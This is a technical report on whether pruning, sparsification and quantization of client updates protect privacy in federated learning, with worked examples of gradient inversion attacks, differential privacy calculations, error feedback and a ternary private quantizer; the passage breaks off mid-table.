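# Can pruning, sparsification and quantization protect privacy in federated learning without added noise?

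## What federated learning sends, how it is compressed, and what privacy means here

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many devices. Each device, or client, trains the current model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which coordinates the training and combines the changes from many clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Their examples were predicting the next word a user will type and which photos they will look at again.

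The update a client sends is as large as the model itself, often millions of numbers, and phones upload slowly, so clients often compress it. They send only some of the numbers (sparsification), round them coarsely (quantization), or train a model in which some weights are fixed at zero (pruning). Some researchers argue that discarding this detail also protects the training data. Others have reconstructed training images from compressed updates and think the protection is mostly illusory. The two groups disagree partly because they test different claims under the name "privacy", so this section first specifies what a client sends, who sees it, and what would count as protection.

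### One round of training

*Federated Learning* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes a round in four steps. First, a subset of the clients downloads the current model. Each client then computes a new version from its local data and sends its update to the server. Finally, the server averages the updates to produce the next model.

Write w for the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. Client k starts from w and ends with its own weights wₖ, and its update is the difference

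Hₖ = wₖ − w.

The server adds the average of these differences to w, usually weighting each client's difference in proportion to its number of examples.

How the client gets from w to wₖ strongly affects privacy. Training uses the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error would rise as each weight increased. A small step against the gradient reduces the error. In the simplest scheme, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each client computes one gradient over all its data and takes one step. In their main proposal, federated averaging (FedAvg), the client divides its n examples into batches of B, takes a step after each batch, and goes through the data E times (E "epochs") before it sends anything. That makes E·n/B steps per round, so a client with 500 examples, batches of 50 and five epochs takes 50 steps.

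Under FedSGD, the server receives an exact gradient, computed at weights it knows. Under FedAvg, it receives only the accumulated change over many steps, most of them taken at intermediate weights it never sees (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*). Papers on attacks often use "gradient" for both. This report uses "update" for both and "gradient" only in its narrow sense.

### How an update reveals data

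The data processing inequality implies that an update cannot contain more information than the data that produced it. McMahan and colleagues cited this in favour of federated learning and added that an update will generally contain much less. A footnote in the same paper shows that an update can still reveal private data. If the model takes as input a list of the words that occur in a text, with one weight per word, the gradient is non-zero only for words the user typed, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words those were.

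A model with a single layer gives away even more. Let the prediction be w·x, where x is the input, and let the error be ½(w·x − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient for one example is

(w·x − y)·x,

which is the input multiplied by a single number. If x is a greyscale photograph, the gradient is the same photograph with its contrast changed, or its negative.

Deep networks scramble the input more thoroughly, and no such formula exists for most of them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an attacker can search for the input instead. The attacker fills a dummy image with random noise, gives it a random label, and passes both through the same model with the same weights w. This yields a dummy gradient, which the attacker compares with the gradient g that the client sent. Ordinary training would now adjust the weights. The attacker holds the weights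 still and adjusts the dummy image x′ and label y′, step by step, so as to shrink the distance

‖∇ℓ(x′, y′; w) − g‖²,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. As the two gradients draw together, the dummy image usually draws close to the real one. The attack needs no sample of similar data and no cooperation from the client. It works because the server already has everything else that went into the gradient: the model, its weights and the error function.

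The original version worked on batches of up to eight images, each up to 64 × 64 pixels. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, a survey by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that later attacks commonly work out the labels first, which is often possible directly from the gradient, and then search only for the images. Many also compare the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them, and penalise dummy images that are rougher than natural photographs. All of these are called reconstruction attacks, or gradient inversion.

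With compression, the client sends φ(g) instead of g, where φ is the compressor. The attacker can match the dummy gradient to φ(g) without allowing for the compression, or can allow for it, for example by applying φ to the dummy gradient as well. The second kind of attack is called adaptive because its designer knows the defence. Experiments with the two kinds of attack have led to quite different conclusions about the same compressors.

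### The compressors at work on six numbers

Suppose a client's update consists of six numbers, (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05, 0.4). The table shows what each compressor makes of it.

| Compressor | What the server receives | Deterministic or random |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05, 0.4) | Deterministic |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6, 0, 0) | Deterministic |
| Rand-k, with k = 2, when the draw picks positions 2 and 6 | (0, −0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.4) | Random positions, exact values |
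| Uniform rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.5 | (1, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5) | Deterministic |
| Stochastic rounding to multiples of 0.5, one possible draw | (1, 0, 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5) | Random |
| Sign only | (+, −, +, −, +, +) | Deterministic |
| Pruning mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0, 0.1, −0.6, 0, 0.4) | Deterministic once the mask is fixed |

Top-k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, and rand-k keeps k entries at random positions. *Sparsified SGD with Memory* (Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi, 2018) gives the standard definitions. If the client multiplies the entries kept by rand-k by d/k, where d is the length of the vector, the result equals the original vector on average. In the example the factor is 3, and the server would receive (0, −0.9, 0, 0, 0, 1.2). The random positions are usually not secret. In the scheme of Konečný and colleagues, the client and the server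 share the seed that generates the positions, because sending a seed takes fewer bits than sending a list. The server then knows which entries it has and, unless the client also quantizes them, has their exact values.

The server may also receive dropped entries later. Heavy sparsification tends to slow training, and Stich and colleagues analysed a common remedy in which the client stores whatever it left out and adds it to the next update before compressing again. After the top-2 step above, the client's memory holds (0, −0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.05, 0.4). If the next round produces the same update, the sum is (0.8, −0.6, 0.2, −0.6, 0.1, 0.8), and the client sends the first and sixth entries. The sixth is 0.8, the total of its values from both rounds. With such a memory, much of what compression removes from one message reaches the server in a later one, added to newer values.

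Quantization keeps all positions and coarsens the values. Uniform rounding takes each number to the nearest allowed level. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest levels. For a number v between neighbouring levels a and b,

v becomes b with probability (v − a)/(b − a), and a otherwise.

For example, 0.8 lies between 0.5 and 1, so it becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, and the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The entry −0.3, which became 0 in the table, does so with probability 0.4 and becomes −0.5 with probability 0.6. Because the errors average to zero, they tend to cancel when the server adds many clients' updates.

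Designs differ in where they put the levels. *Distributed Mean Estimation with Limited Communication* (2016) spaces them evenly between the smallest and largest entries of the client's own vector. With only two levels, every number in the example becomes either −0.6 or 0.8. The entry 0.1 is halfway between them and becomes either one with equal chance, while the two extreme entries stay the same. Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, instead scale the levels by the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squares, here about 1.12) and send that length at full 32-bit precision. In both designs, the levels depend on the client's data. SignSGD, by Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), is the extreme case of deterministic quantization and sends one bit per entry for its sign, positive or negative.

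Pruning acts on the model and only indirectly on the update. A mask of ones and zeros switches off some weights, typically those with small magnitudes, and the update has no entries for them. In the example, the mask keeps the small entry 0.1 and drops the larger −0.3 because it depends on the size of the weights rather than the size of the change. In *Federated Pruning* (2022), the server holds the mask and sends out a reduced model. Other schemes let each client choose its own mask, which then depends on that client's data. *PriPrune* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds another mask for privacy, which the client applies only to the copy it sends while it continues to train the unpruned weights, so in effect it sparsifies the message. Papers on attacks often use "gradient pruning" to mean setting small entries of an update to zero, though this is also sparsification.

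Konečný and colleagues cut the size of the compressed layers' updates by a factor of 256, with only a minor slowdown in training. They applied a random rotation to even out the sizes of the entries, then used random sparsification to keep 6.25% of them and stochastic rounding to reduce each to two bits. People understandably expect a message so much smaller to reveal less about the data.

### Who attacks, and what the attack is after

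Most of this literature treats the server as the attacker. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but stores and analyses what the clients send. A malicious server also tampers with the model before sending it out, so that the clients' updates reveal more. For example, it might add a large layer at the front of the model, designed so that individual training examples leave separate traces in the update. Du and colleagues consider such tampering a lesser danger in practice because clients can easily detect it, but this assumes that clients check for it.

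Honest-but-curious attackers also differ in what they know, and Du and colleagues rank assumptions about this knowledge from weakest to strongest. Every server has the model, the update, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples. General knowledge, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, is nearly as easy to get. Stronger attacks assume the server also knows what kind of data the client holds, its local batch size and learning rate, or certain averages computed inside the network. Knowledge of how the clients compress their updates belongs among the weakest assumptions in such a ranking, because the server normally has it in order to decode the updates.

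Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In one construction, additive secret sharing, each client splits every number into random pieces that add up to it and gives each piece to a different party. No party learns anything from its own pieces, but each party adds up the pieces it receives, and these totals add up to the sum over all clients. The sum is exact, so the protection depends on how many clients contribute to it and how different they are.

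Besides reconstructing training data, an attacker can attempt membership inference. Here the attacker already has a particular record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on people with a certain disease, learning that the patient's scan was included reveals their diagnosis. The server can attempt this attack using the updates, and anyone who obtains the finished model can attempt it using the model. Membership is only one bit of information, so a compressed update could well be too coarse to yield a recognisable image but still reveal whether the scan was in the training data.

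### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, or DP, avoids the need to list attacks. It limits how much the output of a computation may depend on any one contribution, and the limit holds for every observer, whatever the observer knows or computes. Let M be a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as an update or a trained model. In the form given in the survey *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

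Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one contribution. When ε is small, any output is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it, so an observer can infer little about whether that data was included. With ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. With ε = 10, which *How to DP-fy ML* describes as the upper end of the usual range in deep learning, the factor rises to about 22,000, and the worst-case guarantee is weak. The term δ allows for rare failures. In the worst case, each record is completely exposed with probability δ, so δ should be far below one divided by the number of records.

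The probabilities in this definition come from the procedure's own random choices, so discarding detail is not enough by itself to satisfy it. A deterministic compressor makes no random choices, and a random one may not make the kind the definition requires.

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. At record level, neighbouring databases differ in a single training example. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) defines user-level neighbours as databases in which all users but one have the same data, while the remaining user's data may change arbitrarily. User-level privacy is what matters to the owner of a phone that holds thousands of typed sentences. A record-level guarantee implies a user-level one, but a weak one. In an example from *How to DP-fy ML*, each user contributes at most 20 examples, and a record-level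 guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ at user level.

The usual way to obtain DP has two steps. A client or server first clips each contribution: if the length of the vector exceeds a bound C, it scales the vector down to length C. Without clipping, a single odd example could change a gradient by any amount, and no fixed quantity of noise would cover it. Next comes random Gaussian noise in every coordinate. For ε below 1, the classical formula for its standard deviation is

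σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

if neighbours differ by the presence or absence of one clipped vector. Take the six numbers from before and C = 1. Clipping turns them into roughly (0.71, −0.27, 0.09, −0.53, 0.04, 0.36). For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives σ ≈ 9.7, more than ten times the largest entry.

Noise on that scale is tolerable only because the updates are averaged, and the remaining error depends greatly on who adds the noise. If a trusted server adds it once to the sum of 10,000 clipped updates (central DP), the average has an error of about 0.001 per coordinate. If every client adds the same amount of noise on its own device (local DP), the separate errors partly cancel, but the average still has an error of about 0.1, which is a hundred times larger and as large as some of the entries themselves. *I need a better description* (2021), a study of what users expect from differential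 privacy, describes the tradeoff in terms of trust. Central DP requires someone trustworthy to hold the raw contributions, while local DP protects people even from the party that collects them. Secure aggregation allows arrangements in between, such as Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine's *DDP-SA* (2026), in which clients add noise themselves and then secret-share the result.

Two properties of DP matter for compression. The first is post-processing, which means that computing on a DP output can't weaken its guarantee unless the computation uses the data again. A client that adds enough noise and then rounds the result therefore keeps its guarantee, but rounding before adding noise needs a separate analysis. The second is composition, under which each further release from the same data weakens the overall guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1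 give ε = 10. Finer methods give smaller totals. The privacy of a whole training run therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the guarantee for each compressed update.

### Three claims under one name

"Compression protects privacy" can mean that compression discards information about the data, that known attacks fail against compressed updates, or that a formal guarantee such as differential privacy (DP) holds.

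Chu and colleagues start from the idea of discarded information. Their intuition is that a model with fewer parameters holds less sensitive information, and they try to make it exact through mutual information, the average amount that the updates reveal about the client's data. For a single round, with pruning rate p and batch size B, their upper bound is

1 + (1 − p)/(2 ln 2) − 2 log B + 2Δ + r·log(2πe),

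where r is the size of the largest part of the gradient whose covariance matrix is non-singular and Δ depends on that matrix. The bound does fall as p rises, and it holds for any attack. Yet if p runs from 0 to 1, the term containing it falls only from 0.72 to 0, while each coordinate counted in r adds about 4.1 bits to the last term. Unless pruning also changes r or Δ, it hardly moves the bound. The paper itself allows that the bound may be far from the actual leakage.

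Evidence for this first claim would be a bound or estimate, covering all rounds together, that is small enough to rule out the harm in question. A high compression ratio is not enough. For a model with a million weights, the factor of 256 that Konečný and colleagues reached still leaves 125,000 bits per client per round. An uncompressed 32 × 32 colour image takes 24,576 bits, so the message could hold five of them, whether or not anyone can extract them. Mutual information is also an average, so a low value does not rule out full disclosure of a person's record. A procedure that published a 1,000-bit record in full one time in a hundred, and nothing otherwise, would leak only 10 bits on average.

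The claim about attacks is the oldest. Zhu and colleagues found that their attack no longer produced recognisable images once more than about 20% of a gradient's entries were set to zero, and they called "gradient pruning" (sparsification) the most effective defence that doesn't change the training set-up. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) still describes its training framework as more "privacy-friendly" the fewer layers a client transmits. Du and colleagues tested recent attacks more carefully, in realistic training, and also found that simple processing of the update, including quantization, defeats them. But Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, conclude from their own stronger attack that nobody should treat privacy as a by-product of compression.

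When an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the data are safe or the attack was poor. An experiment meant to show that compression protects privacy should therefore use an attacker who knows the compression method and exploits it. Chu and colleagues built such an attack for pruned models. It first recovers the client's pruning mask, and it beat the generic version in every setting they compared. The experiment should also report how the worst-protected examples fared, and count a recognisable reconstruction of a face as a success even if its pixels differ from the original.

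The formal claim requires a proof that covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output. The proof must state the unit of protection, the values of ε and δ for the whole run, and any assumptions about the data or training. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023), whose subtitle says that quantization "achieves privacy", draws on earlier work that treats compression error as measurable noise and tries to count it toward the privacy guarantee, as the standard recipe does with Gaussian noise. Since a method may contain both compression and added noise, the proof must also specify which randomness provides the guarantee. *Federated Learning with Sparsification-Amplified Privacy and Adaptive Optimization* (2020) states that its rand-k step provides no DP guarantee by itself and only strengthens the one provided by Gaussian noise. Vague guarantees are also common enough outside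 research that NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating the promises made by vendors of DP software.

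## Why ordinary compression fails the test of differential privacy

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a single pair that the server can reliably tell apart refutes it. Such pairs are easy to find for all the standard compressors. The calculations below assume that the server reads each client's message separately and that the client's choice of training examples is fixed, so the compressor is the only source of randomness.

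Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, describe DP as a limit on how well an observer can distinguish two datasets. The observer sees one output, knows that it came from either D or its neighbour D′, and has to decide which. Let a be the chance of answering D′ when the truth is D, and b the chance of the opposite mistake. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every neighbouring pair and every way of deciding,

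a + e^ε · b ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · a + b ≥ 1 − δ.

An observer who never errs has a = b = 0, and both conditions become δ ≥ 1. That guarantees nothing, because every procedure satisfies DP with δ = 1, including one that publishes the data. δ also has a lower bound when the observer can be certain only some of the time. If, with probability s, D produces an output that is impossible under D′, then δ must be at least s, however large ε is.

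### Deterministic compressors

Top-k, sign compression, magnitude pruning and rounding to the nearest level always turn the same update into the same message. Suppose that D and D′ lead to different messages. The message from D then has probability 1 under D and probability 0 under D′, and the definition of DP requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No finite ε can satisfy this unless δ = 1.

Even a very small change in the data can change what the server receives. Take again the update (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05, 0.4), and suppose that replacing one training example changes the first entry to 0.79. Top-2 sends that entry exactly, so the server receives 0.79 instead of 0.8. Sign compression hides this change, but it would reveal a change in the fifth entry from 0.05 to −0.01, because the sign flips. With magnitude pruning, a weight close to the cut-off can cross it and alter the mask. Even if the mask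 stays the same, the server receives the remaining entries exactly, including any changes in them.

Clipping the update first doesn't help. It limits how far apart the two updates can be, but a deterministic compressor fails the test if the two messages differ at all. Making the compression extremely coarse doesn't help either. Replacing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so a deterministic compressor that sent the same message for every pair of neighbouring datasets would have to send the same message for all datasets of that size. The server could then learn nothing from the message about the individuals or the task.

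The argument applies well beyond compression. In a textbook chapter, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, illustrate why privacy needs randomness with a company that announces that its 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. It hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out the newcomer's salary:

26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000.

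Rounding would make this result less precise but would not protect the newcomer much. If the company had rounded both averages to the nearest $1,000, the newcomer's salary would still have to be between $604,500 and $655,500.

### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding needs separate analysis because it is random. Suppose the allowed levels are the multiples of 0.1, and call the gap between two neighbouring levels a cell. A value moves to the top of its cell with probability equal to the fraction of the cell below it, and otherwise to the bottom. The table shows the results for a single coordinate whose value differs between two neighbouring datasets.

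| Values under D and D′ | Possible results under D | Possible results under D′ | Smallest ε with δ = 0 | Smallest δ for any finite ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.42 | 0.2 (50%), 0.3 (50%) | 0.4 (80%), 0.5 (20%) | None | 1 |
| 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.2 (90%), 0.3 (10%) | 0.2 (10%), 0.3 (90%) | About 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.2 (100%) | 0.2 (50%), 0.3 (50%) | None | 0.5 |

The values 0.25 and 0.42 can never produce the same result, so whatever the server receives reveals which dataset the client holds, just as with a deterministic compressor.

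Rounding does give some protection to 0.21 and 0.29. Each can become 0.2 or 0.3, and the probability of each result differs by a factor of 9 between them, so ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. That might be acceptable if the client sent a single number, but the server sees every coordinate. Because the client rounds each one independently, the values of ε add up, and ten coordinates that differ in this way already give ε = 22. The protection also weakens as values get closer to 0.2 or 0.3. For 0.201 and 0.299, the factor is 99.

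The guarantee also fails for 0.20 and 0.25, although both values belong to the same cell. Because 0.20 is an allowed level, quantization never changes it. The value 0.25 becomes 0.3 half the time, so anyone who sees 0.3 knows that the original value was not 0.20. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and δ is at least 0.5.

*Killing Two Birds with One Stone* uses the same grid to illustrate its argument. It counts two values in one cell as protected if they round to the same level. It also gives an example of values in separate cells that the server can always distinguish, so it adds binomial noise after rounding. Values within one cell, such as 0.20 and 0.25, also need this noise. Values in adjacent cells, such as 0.25 and 0.35, can both round to the level they share, but each can also round to a level that the other can't.

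The most favourable case for rounding is a very small change. If a coordinate moves from 0 to 0.001, it has only a 1% chance of becoming 0.1, and most of the time the server notices nothing. But one training example usually affects many coordinates. In a language model, the weights that represent a word often have a gradient of exactly zero if the word doesn't occur in the client's text. Suppose one added sentence contains a new word and moves 300 such weights from 0 to 0.001. The chance that at least one of them rounds up to 0.1 is

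1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A single non-zero entry is then proof that the client typed the word, because exact zeros always stay zero.

Quantizers that derive their levels from the data are even less private. QSGD sends the update's length at full precision, and for the six-number update that length is about 1.1236. If the last entry changes from 0.4 to 0.41, the length becomes about 1.1272, which distinguishes the two datasets however the entries are rounded. A quantizer that spaces its levels between the smallest and largest entries has a similar weakness because it sends both of those entries exactly.

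Researchers who design private quantizers accept that ordinary rounding isn't enough for differential privacy. Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023) observe in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* that with a fixed set of levels, each value can only round to the same two levels, which "immediately breaks differential privacy". They add that if the highest level equals the largest permitted input, that input always rounds to itself. Their mechanism therefore extends the levels beyond the range of inputs and randomly chooses which levels are available.

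### Random sparsification

Rand-k chooses positions at random but sends the values at those positions exactly. Suppose the updates from D and D′, each with d entries, differ in only one coordinate. With probability k/d, rand-k picks that coordinate, and the server sees a value that only one of the two datasets could have produced. Otherwise the messages are identical. Hence

δ = k/d

for every finite ε. Multiplying the chosen entries by d/k, as clients often do to keep the average correct, changes nothing, because the server can divide by the same number.

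If the updates differ in m coordinates, the server can tell them apart whenever rand-k picks at least one of these. The probability of that is

δ = 1 − C(d − m, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With six entries and k = 2, δ is 0.33 for one differing coordinate, 0.6 for two, and 1 for five or six. For a model with a million weights of which the client sends 1%, δ is 0.01 for one differing coordinate, about 0.63 for a hundred and more than 0.9999 for a thousand. Replacing a training example in a dense neural network usually changes nearly every entry of the gradient, so in practice δ is close or equal to 1.

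Even a δ of 0.01 would be a poor guarantee. Sarwate and colleagues note that a procedure that publishes one of n records, chosen at random, has δ = 1/n. With 100 records, δ would be 0.01, yet one person's record would be completely exposed. Rand-k similarly exposes a few random coordinates completely and protects the rest.

*Federated Learning with Sparsification-Amplified Privacy and Adaptive Optimization* attributes the failure to the fact that rand-k randomizes only which positions are kept. Those positions are chosen independently of the data, so they reveal nothing about it, but the values at them contain private information that rand-k does not disguise.

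A more recent attempt to get DP from compression without added noise leads to almost the same calculation. In *Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy*, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2026) study networks in which devices exchange compressed messages directly with their neighbours. They say that the randomness of a general compressor is "insufficient to ensure privacy", because their class of compressors includes one that leaves its input unchanged. They therefore have each device send zero with probability q and its compressed message otherwise, and prove that this satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − q.

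The guarantee is very weak despite the zero in that result, because δ is the probability that the device sends its ordinary message. In their simulations q was 0.2, so δ was 0.8. To bring δ down to 10⁻⁵, a device would have to stay silent in all but one of every 100,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues also ran a reconstruction attack that tried to match the gradient. It recovered a device's data from an uncompressed algorithm but failed against theirs with q = 0.2. Evidently an attack can fail even when the formal guarantee is this weak.

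### What discarding information does guarantee

Compression does put a real limit on what the server can learn, though of a different kind from DP. Let X be the client's data, U the update and M the compressed message, and let I stand for mutual information. The client computes M from U, using at most some random numbers that have nothing to do with X. The data processing inequality then gives

I(X; M) ≤ I(X; U).

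The compressed message cannot reveal more about the data, on average, than the original update. A message of L bits also has at most 2^L possible values, so

I(X; M) ≤ L.

Both limits apply to every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power. They require no assumption about how the compressor works.

The post-processing property of DP is closely related to this inequality, but an ordinary update has no DP guarantee to preserve. For such an update, it follows only that compression doesn't make privacy worse.

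The limit on message length does not depend on the original update, but it is very loose for models of ordinary size. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that sending only signs shrinks the message about 32-fold, from a 32-bit number to a single bit per parameter. For a model with a million parameters, the message is still 1,000,000 bits long, enough to hold 40 uncompressed 32 × 32 colour images at 24,576 bits each. Ordinary image compression can store many images in fewer bits, so the message could hold even more of them.

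The number of bits in a message therefore rules out the disclosure of all of a client's data at once, but not of one image, or even 40. In one experiment in *Federated Learning with Sparsification-Amplified Privacy and Adaptive Optimization*, each client held 500 images of this size, or about 12.3 million bits of pixel data. If all those bits were independent and random, a single message of a million signs would leave at least 11.3 million of them undetermined. But the client cannot choose which images the undetermined bits belong to, and after 13 rounds its messages would together contain more bits than the images.

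Differential privacy limits how strongly a message depends on any one record, and the size of the message doesn't determine that dependence. Small secrets are harder to protect by limiting the number of bits. Whether a patient's scan was in the training data is only one bit of information, and even a compressor that reduced the whole update to a single sign could give a different result with and without the scan. A client that sent a million random coin flips, however, would reveal nothing about its data.

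### How repeated rounds restore what compression removes

Training takes many rounds, and the client usually computes its updates from the same data each time. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, states as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy, whatever technique is used. Compression makes each answer, here the client's update, less accurate, but the methods that let training succeed despite compression tend to make the answers accurate again when taken together.

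Unbiased rounding can reveal a value over many rounds because its random errors cancel when the server averages the results. Suppose a coordinate equals 0.23 in every round and the levels are multiples of 0.1. The server receives 0.2 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. A single result has a typical error of about 0.046, but the average of 100 independent results has an error of only about 0.0046, and the average of 10,000 about 0.0005. Deterministic rounding would reveal less in the long run, because it would give 0.2 every time and repetition would add no information.

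Jin and colleagues make use of the same effect with signs. Ordinary sign compression sends a plus for 0.05 and for 0.4 alike. Their stochastic version sends a plus for the value g with probability

(b + g)/(2b),

where b is at least as large as the largest entry in absolute value. With b = 1, the value 0.05 produces a plus 52.5% of the time and the value 0.4 produces one 70% of the time. A single sign hardly distinguishes them. After 400 rounds, the share of plus signs has a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, and the two values are easy to tell apart. Jin and colleagues chose this design because training with plain signs can fail when clients hold different kinds of data, and the size of the entries is part of what is missing. To provide DP, they designed a separate compressor.

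Real gradients change as the model improves, so the server recovers their average over the rounds rather than the exact gradient from any one round. This average is most informative when the model changes slowly. If a malicious server repeatedly sent a client the same model, and the client used the same examples each time, the client's messages would differ only in their rounding errors.

The guarantee deteriorates in the same way under composition. For the values 0.21 and 0.29, independent rounding gives ε = 2.2 in one round and ε = 220 over 100 rounds. For rand-k with one differing coordinate and k/d = 0.01, the chance that the client has sent that coordinate at least once is 63% after 100 rounds and more than 99% after 500.

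Plain top-k sparsification can leave out the same small entries every time, which might make it seem safer in this respect. But training often suffers as a result, and the usual remedy is error feedback, the client-side memory described earlier. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, show why such a remedy is needed. In one of their examples, the gradient of a single weight is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The average gradient is 0.25, so the weight should decrease, but the average sign is −0.5, so training on signs alone makes it increase.

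Write eₜ for the remainder in the client's memory at the start of round t, and γgₜ for the new step (the gradient times the step size γ). Each round of their algorithm then computes

pₜ = γgₜ + eₜ, mₜ = C(pₜ), eₜ₊₁ = pₜ − mₜ.

Here mₜ is the message and C the compressor. If e₀ = 0, adding up T rounds makes all the remainders cancel except the last:

m₀ + … + m_{T−1} = γ(g₀ + … + g_{T−1}) − e_T.

The server can add up the messages as they arrive. It then knows the sum of all the client's steps, apart from one remainder.

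Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this remainder stays bounded. For top-k, the expected square of its length is at most

4(1 − κ)γ²σ²/κ²,

where κ = k/d and σ² is an upper bound on the expected squared length of the gradient. If the client sends 1% of the entries, the remainder can be as long as about 199 steps of length γσ. That is a large backlog, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds it corresponds to an error of at most about 0.02σ in the average gradient, although the client sent only one entry in a hundred each time. As Karimireddy and colleagues put it, "eventually, all the gradient information is transmitted".

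The server learns the sum of the steps, not each gradient, which may make it harder to reconstruct a particular example. But error feedback makes DP harder to prove, because a training example that the client uses in only one round can affect the remainder, and through it the messages in many later rounds, and the proof has to account for all of them. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the memory on the server, where it corrects only the error from combining the clients' signs. They warn that combining client-side error feedback with their private compressor may increase the leakage, and they leave calculating the increase to future work.

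## Quantizers redesigned so that their own randomness satisfies differential privacy

Ordinary rounding fails because each value can reach only one or two levels, so some messages rule out some inputs. A quantizer avoids this problem if every message it can send stays possible for every permitted input. Suppose that clipping keeps all inputs between −c and c and that the quantizer has finitely many outputs. The smallest ε that works with δ = 0 is then

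ε = max ln( P(z | x) / P(z | x′) ),

where the maximum runs over all outputs z and all pairs of inputs x and x′. If no output's probability can fall to zero, or come arbitrarily close to it, every ratio is bounded and ε is finite. The client needs no separate noise step because the random rounding itself provides the guarantee. This is the strongest form of the claim that compression protects privacy, and for some quantizers researchers have proved it.

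### The ternary compressor

Jin, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoff with f-Differential Privacy*, analyse a compressor with three outputs. For an entry x between −c and c, it gives

- 1 with probability (A + x)/(2B),
- 0 with probability 1 − A/B,
- −1 with probability (A − x)/(2B).

The designer fixes A and B in advance, with B ≥ A > c. A zero means the client sends nothing for that entry, so the compressor combines sparsification with one-bit quantization.

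The probability of a zero is the same for every x, so a zero reveals nothing. The output 1 is most likely when x = c and least likely when x = −c, and the ratio of the two probabilities is (A + c)/(A − c). The output −1 gives the same ratio with the inputs exchanged. Hence

ε = ln((A + c)/(A − c)).

With A = 2c, ε is ln 3, about 1.10. As A approaches c, ε grows without limit, because at A = c an input of −c can never produce a 1. When A and B both equal c, the compressor is ordinary stochastic rounding to the levels −c and c.

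B doesn't appear in the formula, so sending fewer entries does not improve ε. With δ = 0, the guarantee depends on the most revealing output, however rarely it occurs. The parameter δ does give credit for rarity. If ε = 0, δ has to cover the largest difference between the probabilities that two inputs give to the same set of outputs. For the output 1, that difference is

(A + c)/(2B) − (A − c)/(2B) = c/B,

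and no other set of outputs gives a larger one. The compressor therefore also satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = c/B.

To estimate x, the server multiplies the output by B. The result equals x on average, since

B · [(A + x)/(2B) − (A − x)/(2B)] = x.

Its square is B² whenever the output is not zero, which happens with probability A/B, so the average square is AB and the variance is

AB − x².

The table gives some examples.

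| A | B | Entries sent | ε with δ = 0 | δ with ε = 0 | Variance at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | 100% | None | 1 | c² |
| 2c | 2c | 100% | 1.10 | 0.5 | 4c² |
| 2c | 8c | 25% | 1.10 | 0.125 | 16c² |
| 4c | 4c | 100% | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16c² |
| 20c | 20c | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 400c² |

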